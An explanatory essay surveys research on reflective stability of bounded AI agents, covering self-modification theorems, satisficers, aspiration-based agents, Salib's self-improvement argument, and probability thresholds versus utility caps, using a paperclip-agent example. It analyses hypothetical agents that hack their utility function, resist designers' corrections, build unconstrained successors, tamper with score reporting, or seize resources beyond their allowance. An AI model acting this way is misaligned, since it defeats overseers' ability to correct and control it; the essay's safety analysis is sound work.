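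Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to make its utility function return 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent types the command, because every later step then gets the top score. After that, it might care only about stopping anyone from changing the function back. An ignorant agent is indifferent to the command and might damage its own program by accident. A realistic agent doesn't type the command, because it predicts that with a guaranteed score it would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games.

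For the realistic agent, the value of taking action a after history h is

Q(h, a) = E[u + γ × V(h′, π′)].

Here u is the score for the next step, h′ is the history after that step, π′ is the policy that a installs, and V is the total discounted score the agent can expect once π′ takes over. The present utility function does all the scoring. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first policy, π₁, is optimal by this measure, every later policy πₜ that the agent adopts satisfies

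Q(h, πₜ(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h))

for every history the agent actually reaches. The proof goes one step at a time. If the agent installed a policy that would do worse than π₁ after some observation it thinks possible, keeping π₁ would have had a higher value, so the agent wasn't choosing optimally.

The theorem assumes that the agent starts out choosing perfectly and knows which of its actions will change it, and how. It also assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about the world take self-modification itself into account. Everitt and colleagues regard this last assumption as an advantage because designers don't have to penalize self-modification, and such a penalty would rule out useful changes such as faster code.

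Stability also has drawbacks. If the designers meant to set the deadline at noon tomorrow but typed noon next year, a realistic agent would resist the correction. If they meant the agent to keep learning what they want, it might rewrite itself to stop learning. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent, so it doesn't rule out the chess player tampering with the chessboard program to make it report wins.

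### Changes that cost the agent nothing

The theorem protects the agent's score, which is a weaker guarantee than it sounds when the goal is bounded. The paperclip agent's score depends only on whether the tray holds ten clips at noon, so most pairs of futures score the same. If the goal were instead to make as many clips as possible, almost any two futures would score differently.

Suppose it is one minute to noon and ten clips are on the tray. The agent could shut itself down, or it could replace itself with a program that makes clips forever out of anything it can find. If the replacement leaves the tray alone until noon, both options have the same value, so both are optimal and the theorem permits either. Everitt and colleagues describe the changes their agent might make as "essentially harmless", but they measure harm by the agent's original utility function, which in this case gives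 no weight to anything that happens after noon.

*Model-based Utility Functions* avoids this by assuming that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, on the grounds that self-modification takes effort. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption, which strengthens their theorem by extending it to agents that break ties arbitrarily. But the older assumption is worth building into a bounded agent. A small penalty for creating any successor would do this, provided that the penalty doesn't lapse at noon with everything else. The penalty would need a definition of "successor", and Armstrong's boulder illustrates the problem of finding one.

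### An agent that makes small mistakes

No real system chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to examine how much an agent could lose from a slight imperfection in its choices, utility function, beliefs or discount factor.

They measure the loss at step t as the difference between what an agent could still achieve and what it will achieve, both scored by the original utility function. Each step scores between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of γ, an agent can achieve at most 1/(1 − γ) from any step onward, which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

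Imperfect choice turns out to be the dangerous case. Call an agent an ε-optimiser if its choices are worth at most ε less than the best available. After t steps in which it may have changed itself, its worst-case expected loss is the smaller of

ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ).

A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ when the agent looks ahead from step 1. The agent tolerates losses of up to ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), but never more than the agent has to lose.

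With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 by step 23 and about 1 by step 45. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is all the value the agent could lose. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that does almost exactly this. It runs a series of programs, each of which installs the next. The first 66 do their job perfectly, and from the 67th on they do nothing useful. Discounted to step 1, the loss of everything from step 67 onwards is 0.9^66 × 10, or just under 0.01, so the first program's choice of successor was within its margin of error.

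If the agent couldn't change itself, the first program would still be running at step 67. It would choose again, with the loss now immediate, and would again come within 0.01 of the best option. Self-modification removes this second choice, because a different program is running by then.

| Discount factor (γ) | Most the agent can have ahead of it | Step by which all of it may be lost (ε = 0.01) |
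|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 67 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 918 |

Heavier discounting therefore makes the decline faster. An agent made to care less about the future, in the hope of making it safe, also cares less about what it turns into. A fixed deadline looks better in this respect. If every step before the deadline counts equally, a loss at step 67 counts in full at step 1, and the same two-line argument shows that the expected loss stays at or below ε until the deadline, though there is no protection afterward. Tětek and colleagues leave agents with a finite time and no discounting to future work.

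The other three imperfections concern what the agent knows or wants. For these, Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent chooses perfectly given what it knows and wants. Under that assumption, the worst-case loss is the same whether or not the agent can modify itself, and the loss doesn't grow with time.

| Imperfection | Worst-case loss | Example, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε below the best | smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, all 10 by step 67 |
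| Utility function wrong by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 out of 10 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to ε at each step | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | about 1.65 out of 10 |
| Discounts at γ when the right factor is a higher one, γ* | about (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k = −1/log₂ γ | about 87 out of 100, if γ* is 0.99 |

An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal keeps that goal, so its error stays the same size, but the resulting loss can still be large. Suppose a machine never makes another clip once it breaks. Careful handling never breaks it, and careless handling has a 2% chance of breaking it at each step. An agent that wrongly puts both risks at 1% sees no difference and may always handle the machine carelessly. If it does, it loses about two thirds of the value it could have had, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. An impatient agent can do even worse. With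 γ = 0.9, it prefers seven good steps followed by nothing to waiting seven steps for good ones that never end. Judged with γ = 0.99, that choice loses about 86 points out of 100.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say they don't expect every such agent to do this badly. Their agent can make any change to itself at any time, with nobody watching who could correct it, and its errors can always fall where they do the most damage. Random errors might do far less harm, although Tětek and colleagues suspect that the pattern of growth would be similar across a range of realistic models. They suggest that an agent aware of its own fallibility might be more reluctant to change itself, but note that it would decide this using the same faulty reasoning.

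A loss of value isn't necessarily an expansion either, since the 67th program in the example does nothing useful. The worry for bounded agents is more specifically that several of the limits proposed for them depend on very small differences in score. For example, a penalty of 0.001 was enough to keep the ten-clip agent from trying to seize power. An agent whose choices may be off by 0.01 could ignore a penalty of that size, or adopt a successor that ignores it, and still count as nearly optimal.

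The bound also averages over what might happen, so it allows disasters that are rare enough. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, an agent could adopt a successor that loses everything after a one-in-a-thousand event.

### Satisficers

Both theorems concern agents that try to do as well as possible, or nearly as well. A satisficer doesn't try to do this, and although that might make it seem safer to build, Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that it has no particular reason to remain a satisficer.

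His satisficer values every clip equally and accepts any plan with an expected total of at least nine. Being 90% sure that it has made ten is enough, so it shouldn't recount them endlessly or turn the world into wire. However, an agent that maximises the number of clips will on average make at least as many as one that doesn't, so the satisficer could also reach nine by turning itself into a maximiser. This may well be the easiest way if its other plans are complicated and rewriting itself is simple, and its rule for choosing plans gives it no reason to avoid doing so.

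One of Armstrong's readers described a case in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally, who is satisfied by an expected nine clips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight clips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximiser she would refuse the nine and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she has to become one to meet her standard.

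A satisficer that committed to a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting itself, but it would then already be behaving like a maximiser.

Other readers objected that Armstrong had put the limit in the wrong place. His satisficer caps the expected number of clips, min(E[clips], 9). It would be more natural to cap the number of clips and then take the expectation, E[min(clips, 9)]. A plan with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ clips has an expected total of ten, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it. With the cap inside the expectation, the same plan is worth almost nothing. This change also removes Sally's reason to rewrite herself, because if a tenth clip is worth nothing to her, both strategies are worth 8.5.

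Armstrong replied that an agent with a capped utility function is already a maximiser, of a bounded quantity. That seems right, and it means that a cap doesn't stop the agent from recounting. People therefore use "satisficer" for two kinds of agent. One is a maximiser with a bounded goal, which has a reason to pursue certainty and is covered by the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. The other accepts anything good enough, including becoming a different kind of agent.

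The trouble with this second kind is that it is indifferent to whether it maximises, so its behaviour depends on whichever acceptable plan it happens to consider first. Another reader pointed out that a simple way to get enough of something is often to build a machine that gathers as much of it as possible, and the machine may carry on after its maker is satisfied. Requiring the agent to stay satisfied in future doesn't help much. Armstrong thought that an agent with that requirement would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the satisfactory level, because its estimate could then never fall.

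*Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) therefore lists the properties people would have to ask for explicitly. A properly limited satisficer for some goal would not effectively help a maximiser of the same goal, and would not effectively resist an agent trying to minimise that goal. It would not make large changes to the world for small gains. Other agents would learn little about the future from knowing whether the satisficer existed, and would gain little from converting it to their own goals.

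A reader suggested achieving some of this by fixing the order in which the agent considers its options, starting with those that take the least effort and cause the least disruption. If it has to darken a room, it thinks of the curtains very early, of launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and of destroying the sun so late that it will almost certainly have stopped by then. The idea is appealing, but writing the ordering requires a measure of disruption, as impact penalties do.

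### Agents that avoid doing too well

A satisficer can turn into a maximiser because its standard has no upper limit, so if any plan meets the standard, the plan a maximiser would choose does too. In *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which aims for an expected utility between two bounds, q and r. He presents it as an example of odd behaviour, not as a useful design.

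*Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017) generalises this to agents that maximise f(E[U]), where f is a function that neither rises throughout nor falls throughout. Suppose that three machines make 0, 5 and 10 clips. One of them breaks at random, and the agent must choose between the other two. It wants the expected number of clips, judged before the breakdown, to lie between 4 and 6. Here is one policy that works:

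- Given the machines that make 0 and 5, choose 0.
- Given the machines that make 5 and 10, choose 5.
- Given the machines that make 10 and 0, choose 10.

Each case has a one-in-three chance, so the expected total is (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5. The choices form a cycle that ranks no machine above the others, so they cannot be the only acceptable choices for an expected-utility maximiser. The reverse cycle also gives 5. Every fixed policy that ranks the machines gives an expected total outside the range. For example, always taking the larger number gives (5 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 8.3.

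So not every agent able to rewrite itself will end up as a maximiser, but that doesn't make these agents safe. An agent that wants an expected utility between 0.8 and 1 can get it from an extreme plan with a 90% chance of complete success and a 10% chance of nothing. The upper bound rules out extreme plans only when the agent carries them out efficiently, and an agent can always waste something to stay under the bound. Armstrong thought the design was no better than a satisficer in this respect. He also called it "highly unstable" and expected it to turn quickly into something else, though not usually a maximiser.

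An agent that wants its estimate of success to be between 0.4 and 0.6 also has odd reasons to stay uninformed. If the estimate is already in that range, watching a video that would settle the question can only move it out. If the estimate is 0.3, the agent might get somebody unreliable to watch the video and describe it vaguely, hoping to move the estimate into the range.

### Aspirations

SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, tries to make useful agents whose goals have both a lower and an upper limit. Its agents have "aspirations", which are ranges that certain quantities should fall into. For example, an AI managing the climate might aim to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, whereas a conventional one would maximise some function of temperature and GDP.

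The project distinguishes this from satisficing, in which an agent has a measure where more is better but stops before maximizing it. SatisfIA's researchers want to avoid such a measure because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure usually stops being a good one when people make it a target. Their agent can have a separate range for each of several quantities, and it never combines them into a single score.

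Ranges are usually easier to hit than maxima, so many plans will do, and the agent can pick a safe one. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the agent first ensures that the expected totals fall inside the aspiration set, then selects among the remaining options by performance and safety criteria. Quantilizers instead choose at random among the better plans. According to the same paper, their goals are too restricted for many uses because they rest on a single number.

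Nearly all of the protection comes from the selection step, which uses safety criteria to choose among acceptable plans. If the paperclip agent's aspiration is between nine and eleven clips in expectation, it can meet it by working quietly at the bench. A plan with a 1% chance of seizing the factory next door and making a thousand clips, and a 99% chance of making none, also meets it. Only the safety criteria distinguish the two plans. They give the design an advantage over Armstrong's satisficer, which has no rule for this choice. Building a successor is also an action, so criteria that penalise disruptive actions can penalise it if their measure of disruption covers it.

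SatisfIA's researchers simulate their agents in gridworlds and other small test environments, and aim for formal proofs where possible. A proof that an agent hits its target range would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the agent would keep applying its safety criteria if it could write a successor that hit the same range without those criteria.

### An AI that can't trust its successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that an AI would have a reason not to build a more capable AI even if it wasn't specially designed to hold back. People worry about building a more capable AI because they don't know how to give it their goals, and an AI thinking of building one has the same problem.

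Suppose an AI makes paperclips and counts only the ones it makes itself. If it builds a more capable AI and copies its objective into it, the new machine will count only its own clips, and the two will compete for steel. The first AI could instead have both machines share one objective, or retrain itself. But Salib argues that a trained AI may not care about the objective its developers trained it on. An AI that was rewarded for paperclips it made by bending metal may have come to value the bending. A more capable version might discover that casting clips is quicker and come to value casting instead, which would be a disaster by the first AI's values even though the new version did better on the training objective.

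Researchers have seen systems learn the wrong goal in this way. Salib describes one that earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so it learned to collect every key. When researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. An AI trying to pass on goals like these would have to find them among billions of parameters, and people don't know how to do that either.

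Salib then asks in what order an AI would acquire three abilities: improving itself, recognising that an improved version might not share its goals, and making sure that it does (alignment). An AI that can align its improved versions before it has reason to pause will improve itself as far as it can, but one that recognises the danger first will wait. He thinks recognition will probably come first, then self-improvement, then alignment, because each ability seems to require most of what the one before it requires. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time near human ability, at least if the choice is left to AIs. He also thinks AIs could resist an arms race among themselves, since recent work in game theory suggests that they may find it easier to cooperate than people do.

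An AI could arguably improve itself in many ways that hardly endanger its goals, such as running on faster chips, using better tools or learning more about the world, and it could keep a backup in case something went wrong. Salib grants that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but says that building it might require something as conspicuous as a chip factory, and that a mind running much faster might come to want different things. That last point is speculative. A backup offers limited protection, because an AI whose goals had changed would not want to restore the old ones.

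In contrast, If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost anything, and that the improvements needn't be ones people would like. That argument alone shows only that self-improvement would be useful, which Salib accepts. But the page also imagines an AI that has learned to understand and edit its own weights, or has designed a more comprehensible AI to replace itself. Such an AI could check which goals it was passing on. So the disagreement is largely about whether AIs will learn to read their own goals before or after they learn to make themselves more capable.

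Whether an AI builds a successor may also depend on what it expects to happen if it doesn't. If it expects its developers to retrain it next week, its goals are in danger either way, and building even an unreliable successor may protect them better than doing nothing. People may also keep making AIs more capable regardless of what the AIs prefer.

Salib's argument should be stronger for agents with small goals, because they have little to gain from building a successor. Suppose the paperclip agent has a 0.97 chance of success on its own. A cleverer successor would have a 0.99 chance if it shared the goal, and would use the wire for something else if it didn't. The agent should build it only if the chance that it shares the goal is above 0.97/0.99, or about 98%. An agent that wants as many clips as possible, and could build a successor a thousand times as productive, would do so if that chance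 were above 0.1%.

But the successor has to share the paperclip agent's goal only in the narrow sense that it can be trusted to put ten clips on the tray by noon. A successor that wanted to fill the world with paperclips could easily do that before making more, so it would be acceptable by the agent's own standard.

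## Can it be rational to ignore improbable threats?

Any danger to the tray gives the paperclip agent a reason to guard against it, and the agent can always think of another danger. A lock would stop a burglar from taking the clips, but stopping a meteorite from hitting the workshop would take a telescope and a rocket. An agent that guarded against everything it could imagine would want more resources than the world contains, even with a target of ten clips and a deadline of noon. The neglect threshold, τ, is supposed to limit which dangers the agent considers.

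An agent that maximises expected utility has no such threshold. It defends against a danger if the probability of the danger, multiplied by the loss that the defence would prevent, is greater than the utility it gives up to defend. Suppose the full tray is worth 1 point and the chance of a meteorite before noon is one in a trillion. A perfect shield is then worth a trillionth of a point. If the agent loses nothing by making an effort, it builds the shield. If it would lose 0.0001 points by building the shield, it doesn't build it, and it wouldn't give up that much to prevent any single danger less likely than one in ten thousand. But if it would lose only a billionth of a point by moving the tray away from the window, a danger with a probability of two in a billion is reason enough to move it.

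An agent that is penalised for effort therefore already ignores most improbable dangers, and its cut-off depends on how much effort the defence takes and how much is at stake. A fixed threshold τ leads to different choices mainly when the defence takes almost no effort or the stakes are enormous. The usual argument for a threshold relies on cases with enormous stakes.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks Pascal to hand over the ten livres in his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back 100 livres, but a much lower chance of getting 20,000, because he doubts that the man has that much. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can give Pascal any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will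 use them as promised at one in ten quadrillion.

The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days for it. Pascal sees a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of receiving them, so the offer is worth 10¹⁸/10¹⁶ = 100 days on average, or 99 after subtracting the one he gives up. Pascal maximises expected utility and puts no upper limit on utility, so he hands over the wallet.

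The problem arises because the mugger can raise his promise faster than Pascal's disbelief can grow, even though all the quantities in the story are finite. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* explains that in Yudkowsky's original version, the mugger instead threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. That version is closer to the problem of defence. An agent that wanted as many clips as possible might give its wire to anyone who threatened to destroy enough clips somewhere else. Even without a mugger, it could think of such dangers itself and use all its resources to guard against the most extreme one.

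### Rounding down to zero

The oldest remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace it to a letter that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. According to Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that people may reason this way but don't have to. The philosopher Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that they ought to.

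In the simplest version, the agent deletes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates expected utility as usual. Pascal would delete the outcome in which the mugger delivers on his promise, so he would keep his wallet. Smith's version may limit the paperclip agent less than it seems to. Kosonen notes that when a decision has finitely many possible outcomes, Smith allows the threshold to be lower than every relevant probability, and an agent with a threshold that low ignores nothing.

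Regulators have a more practical version, the *de minimis* principle, which lets them ignore a risk that is small enough. The difficulty is in deciding how small. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, discuss several proposals, most of which they take from the philosopher Martin Peterson:

- A risk is negligible if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But some natural risks are serious, such as radon, and some artificial risks have no natural counterpart.
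- A risk is negligible if nobody could later establish whether it had materialised. But suppose three substances each add half a percentage point to people's risk of death, from a starting level of almost 0%, 1% or 10%. Investigators could identify the victims of the first substance, but they couldn't distinguish the effect of the third from chance. The added risk is the same in each case.
- A risk is negligible if its probability is below a set number, such as one in a million. But it is hard to see why 1.0 in a million should be negligible when 1.00001 in a million is not. Some writers have put the number as high as one in ten thousand.

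Peterson settles on a limit that is vague in the way the limit of "tall" is vague. A committee could work with this, but somebody programming the paperclip agent has to give τ a value.

### Precautions that cost nothing

Suppose the agent can put the tray at either end of the bench. One end is under a loose shelf that has a one-in-two-million chance of falling before noon, and the ends are otherwise equally good. If τ is one in a million, the agent ignores the shelf and has no reason to prefer the safe end. Lundgren and Stefánsson give a similar example in which an analyst ranks paints for a playground purely by health risk. One paint contains a chemical that very slightly raises the risk of cancer, perhaps only for children with some rare condition, and the other doesn't. An analyst who ignores the risk completely has to call the paints equally safe.

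Both examples violate statewise dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one option to another if the first does at least as well whatever happens and better in some possible case. Monton proposes using this principle to break ties, so that the agent puts the tray at the safe end. Beckstead and Thomas reply that this doesn't help when one option is almost, but not quite, better in every case. If the safe end is a millimetre further from the wire, the ends are no longer tied, and the agent puts the tray under the shelf to save a millimetre of reaching.

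Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that an agent that ignores improbable threats is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same odds. It will also refuse any bet on an event it ignores, however good the terms.

The opposite problem arises just above the threshold, where a tiny change in probability can matter far too much. Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent with a threshold would never prefer a chance slightly below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives to a chance slightly above it of creating one. Kosonen adds that someone could charge the agent a substantial sum for raising a probability from just below the threshold to just above. For the ten-clip agent, the whole tray is worth 1, so counting a danger of probability τ instead of ignoring it changes the score by only about τ, which is tiny. For an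 agent whose stakes have no limit, the change can be any size.

A threshold doesn't protect that agent from muggers either. If τ is 0.001 and a mugger can raise the probability of his threat to 0.0011, a large enough threat still outweighs everything else the agent cares about.

### A thousand small dangers

So far, the workshop has faced one threat at a time. Suppose instead that an agent has to look after a tray of clips for ten years, and that the tray faces a thousand independent dangers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying it in any year. Let τ be 0.001. Each danger's yearly probability is a tenth of τ, so the agent ignores them all.

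The tray survives a year only if it escapes every danger. The probability of that is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the chance of losing the tray is about 9.5% a year. Over ten years, the chance of survival is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the agent will probably lose the tray to something it treated as impossible.

If the agent had described the same dangers as one danger, "something destroys the tray", it would have guarded against it. Whether it pays attention depends on how it divides up the possibilities:

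| What the agent counts as one danger | Probability | Above τ = 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|
| One danger over a day | 0.00003% | no |
| One danger over a year | 0.01% | no |
| One danger over eleven years | 0.11% | yes |
| All thousand over a day | 0.03% | no |
| All thousand over a year | 9.5% | yes |
| All thousand over ten years | 63% | yes |

Lundgren and Stefánsson base their main objection on this problem. Suppose each district of a large country considers whether to permit a chemical that has a tiny chance of killing any one resident. The chance of a death in each district is negligible, so every district permits the chemical. Across the country, somebody is almost certain to die, and the principle was never supposed to let people ignore a certain death. Peterson calls a lifetime risk of one in a trillion clearly negligible, but in a population of 10²⁰ people, an average of a hundred million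 would die from it.

Lundgren and Stefánsson reject the obvious answer, which is to add up all the dangers before applying the threshold, because a regulator would then have to consider everyone the chemical might ever affect, along with every other chemical that people might later introduce. No real regulator can do that, and a threshold that requires a complete forecast saves no work. They have also answered two defences of the principle. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) reply to Aven and Seif, who defend it as useful in practice. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) reply to Martin Smith, who proposes ignoring risks that are sufficiently abnormal instead of sufficiently improbable. If abnormality doesn't add up as probability does, his version avoids the disagreement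 between districts, but it could also let an agent ignore a thousand bizarre dangers that together are likely to ruin it.

Adding up the dangers is much easier for the paperclip agent than for a regulator, because the agent has one tray, one deadline and only two outcomes that matter. Beckstead and Thomas describe a suitable rule, tail discounting. The agent considers the probability of getting a result at least as bad as a given one, rather than the probability of each separate event. If that probability is below the threshold, the result counts only for breaking ties. For the ten-year agent, every danger leads to the same result, an empty tray, so it faces a single danger with a probability of 63% and doesn't ignore it.

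Tail discounting would also help with the endless recounting. Once the agent's total chance of failure is below τ, another recount can matter only when choosing between otherwise equal options, so any penalty for effort, however small, is enough to stop the recounting.

Small risks can add up across choices as well as across dangers. Kosonen reports that Isaacs raised a problem in 2016 for agents that ignore small probabilities over a series of decisions, and that Smith and Monton replied that an agent should judge similar decisions together. For example, an agent that takes a negligible risk each time it crosses the corridor should consider the risk of all its crossings. This seems right, but it means the threshold will exclude fewer risks. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that, when thinking about a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse agents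 would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time.

Kosonen describes a case in which maximizing expected value would be terrible advice. Every fifty years, up to 20 million times, Satan offers humanity a coin toss, with bliss for heads and fifty years of torture for tails. The coin is so biased that even if people always accept, the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex (a one followed by a googol zeros). If the bliss is vast enough, accepting every time has the highest expected value, but it almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture. The case for ignoring dangers below some threshold of probability is therefore strongest when a danger stays minute even after the agent has added up every similar danger it will ever face. A danger of 1 in 10,000 a year is far too likely to meet that condition.

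### A money pump, step by step

A money pump is a series of choices in which an agent, following its own preferences, pays for something it could have had for free. Many philosophers take vulnerability to one as a sign of irrational preferences. The driver who went in circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago was in a simple money pump. Kosonen shows that ignoring small probabilities exposes an agent to a subtler kind, and one of her versions involves a danger.

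Suppose a robot with a threshold of τ = 0.001 can leave a bending machine running overnight. The robot earns 1 point if the machine runs safely and 0 if the machine is off. A check at midnight has a 5% chance of showing that the cable is faulty. A machine with a faulty cable has a 1% chance of starting a fire, which would lose the robot 1,000 points.

1. At nine in the evening, the chance of a fire is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, which is below τ. The robot ignores it and values an uninterrupted night's running at 1 point.
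2. If the check finds a fault, the chance of a fire rises to 0.01, which is above τ. Running the machine is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, so the robot would switch it off and get 0.
3. At nine, the robot can foresee this. If it does nothing, the machine will run all night only if the cable is sound, which is worth 0.95 × 1 = 0.95.
4. An electrician offers to lock the machine on, whatever the check shows, for 0.02 points. The robot is still ignoring the fire, so it values this at 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, and it pays.

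The robot could have run exactly the same way that night without paying anything, by turning down the electrician and leaving the switch alone. It also paid to stop itself from responding to a fire hazard. An agent that maximised expected utility would have taken the risk of fire into account from the start, valued the locked machine at about 0.48, and kept the switch.

The robot's preferences violate an axiom called Independence, which says that an agent that prefers one prospect to another should keep that preference when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect. When the cable is faulty, the robot prefers switching the machine off to leaving it on. Mixing in a 95% chance of a sound cable reverses that preference, because it lowers the chance of a fire below the threshold.

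The robot might escape by making a plan and sticking to it. It would refuse the electrician and resolve to leave the machine on even if the cable is faulty. That saves 0.02 points, but it commits the robot to a 1% chance of disaster to gain a single point. Kosonen finds this kind of resolve unreasonable.

It might instead choose whatever looks best now and ignore what it will do later. It would then refuse the electrician too, but other sequences of offers would ruin it. Kosonen's example has a threshold just below 0.01:

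- The agent accepts a gamble with a 1% chance of $10 and a 99% chance of losing a cent.
- If it wins, it can gamble again for a 1% chance of $10,000, at the risk of losing $10.
- If it wins again, it can gamble for a 1% chance of $10,000,000, at the risk of losing $10,000, and so on.

Each gamble looks worthwhile when it comes, but the chance of winning three times in a row is only one in a million, far below the agent's own threshold for considering an outcome. Because the agent repeatedly ignores the future, it ends up pursuing the kind of long shot that the threshold was supposed to rule out.

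*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024), a later version of this work, concludes that the money pump for Independence undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities. The overnight robot would lock the machine on by itself, so the problem arises even if nobody is likely to walk into the workshop with a carefully designed set of offers. The dangers the robot takes into account at nine o'clock differ from those it takes into account at midnight, so a probability threshold threatens reflective stability in the same way as a sliding horizon does.

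### Capping the stakes instead

Designers could bound utility instead of ignoring small probabilities. If utility must stay between 0 and 1, a danger with a probability of one in ten quadrillion can reduce expected utility by at most one part in ten quadrillion, whatever a mugger threatens. A defence that lowers expected utility by more than that isn't worth using. The robot still adds up the thousand dangers to the ten-year tray correctly, and it has no reason to lock its machine on. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory already require bounded utility, so the bound is less of a special fix than it may seem.

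Beckstead and Thomas argue that a cap, like a threshold, has a drawback. They imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 0.999, and then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the reward by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and its owner dies that night.

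There are only three ways to respond:

- Accept every swap, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. A reckless agent gives up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of something vast enough.
- Refuse at some point, which they call timid. A timid agent sometimes won't accept a tiny extra risk for any increase in the reward, however large.
- Deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They mostly leave this option aside.

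The St Petersburg gamble is a problem for reckless agents. It has a 1/2 chance of paying 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8 and so on without end. An expected-utility maximiser with no cap on utility values the gamble more than any prize it could win, so it would always swap its winnings for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar problem arises for reckless theories in general. Under weak further assumptions, a reckless agent would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite reward, so it would always have a reason to expand.

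Caps and thresholds both make an agent timid, and timidity leads to some strange choices. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would already bring someone very close to the cap. Offered a coin toss between that and an hour of misery, they would refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if doing so added one second of misery on tails. If the cap applies to the total amount of good in the world, how much it matters to help people here depends on how much good there is in distant galaxies. Kosonen proves that moral theories that add up everyone's welfare and then cap the total can recommend a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some people.

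These are serious objections to capping the value of human lives, but they have much less force against a cap on paperclips. Nobody minds if the agent places no value on an eleventh clip. Its score also depends only on one particular tray, so clips in other galaxies don't affect it, as they would if the goal were for at least ten clips to exist somewhere. An AI that has to protect people would be harder to cap without wronging someone.

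Another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples does apply to the workshop. The people of a utopia have good evidence that their past was as happy as their present, but they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the world's value is near its cap, a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A benefit to a few people that arrives only if the conspiracy is real might be worth more, because the world's value would then be far below the cap. The ten-clip agent reasons the same way when it recounts a tray that is almost certainly full.

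A cap therefore limits how much an improbable danger can matter, but it can also make the agent focus on improbable dangers once the likely ones are under control. The agent still needs a penalty on effort to make it stop. Together, the cap and the penalty provide most of what τ was supposed to provide, without the money pump. A threshold might still be useful for saving thinking time, but it would then be a concession to limited computation rather than a rule about what matters.

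### When an ordinary danger outgrows the battery

Neither remedy helps against a danger that is likely and serious. Suppose another robot in the building collects batteries and will take the paperclip agent's wire if it can. This threat is well above τ, so the agent has to plan for it. But the agent has only R0, its initial resources, while the rival's resources keep growing.

Suppose the agent's chance of keeping its tray equals its share of the two robots' combined resources. The rival starts with a tenth of what the agent has and doubles its holdings every hour. The agent's chance is 91% at the start, 56% after three hours, 14% after six and 1% after ten. The agent can't keep up with this growth by rearranging a fixed stock of resources. If noon is two hours away, its chance is still 71% at the deadline, so a short horizon helps here too. If noon is ten hours away, the agent must either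 accept that it will probably lose the tray or take resources it isn't supposed to have.

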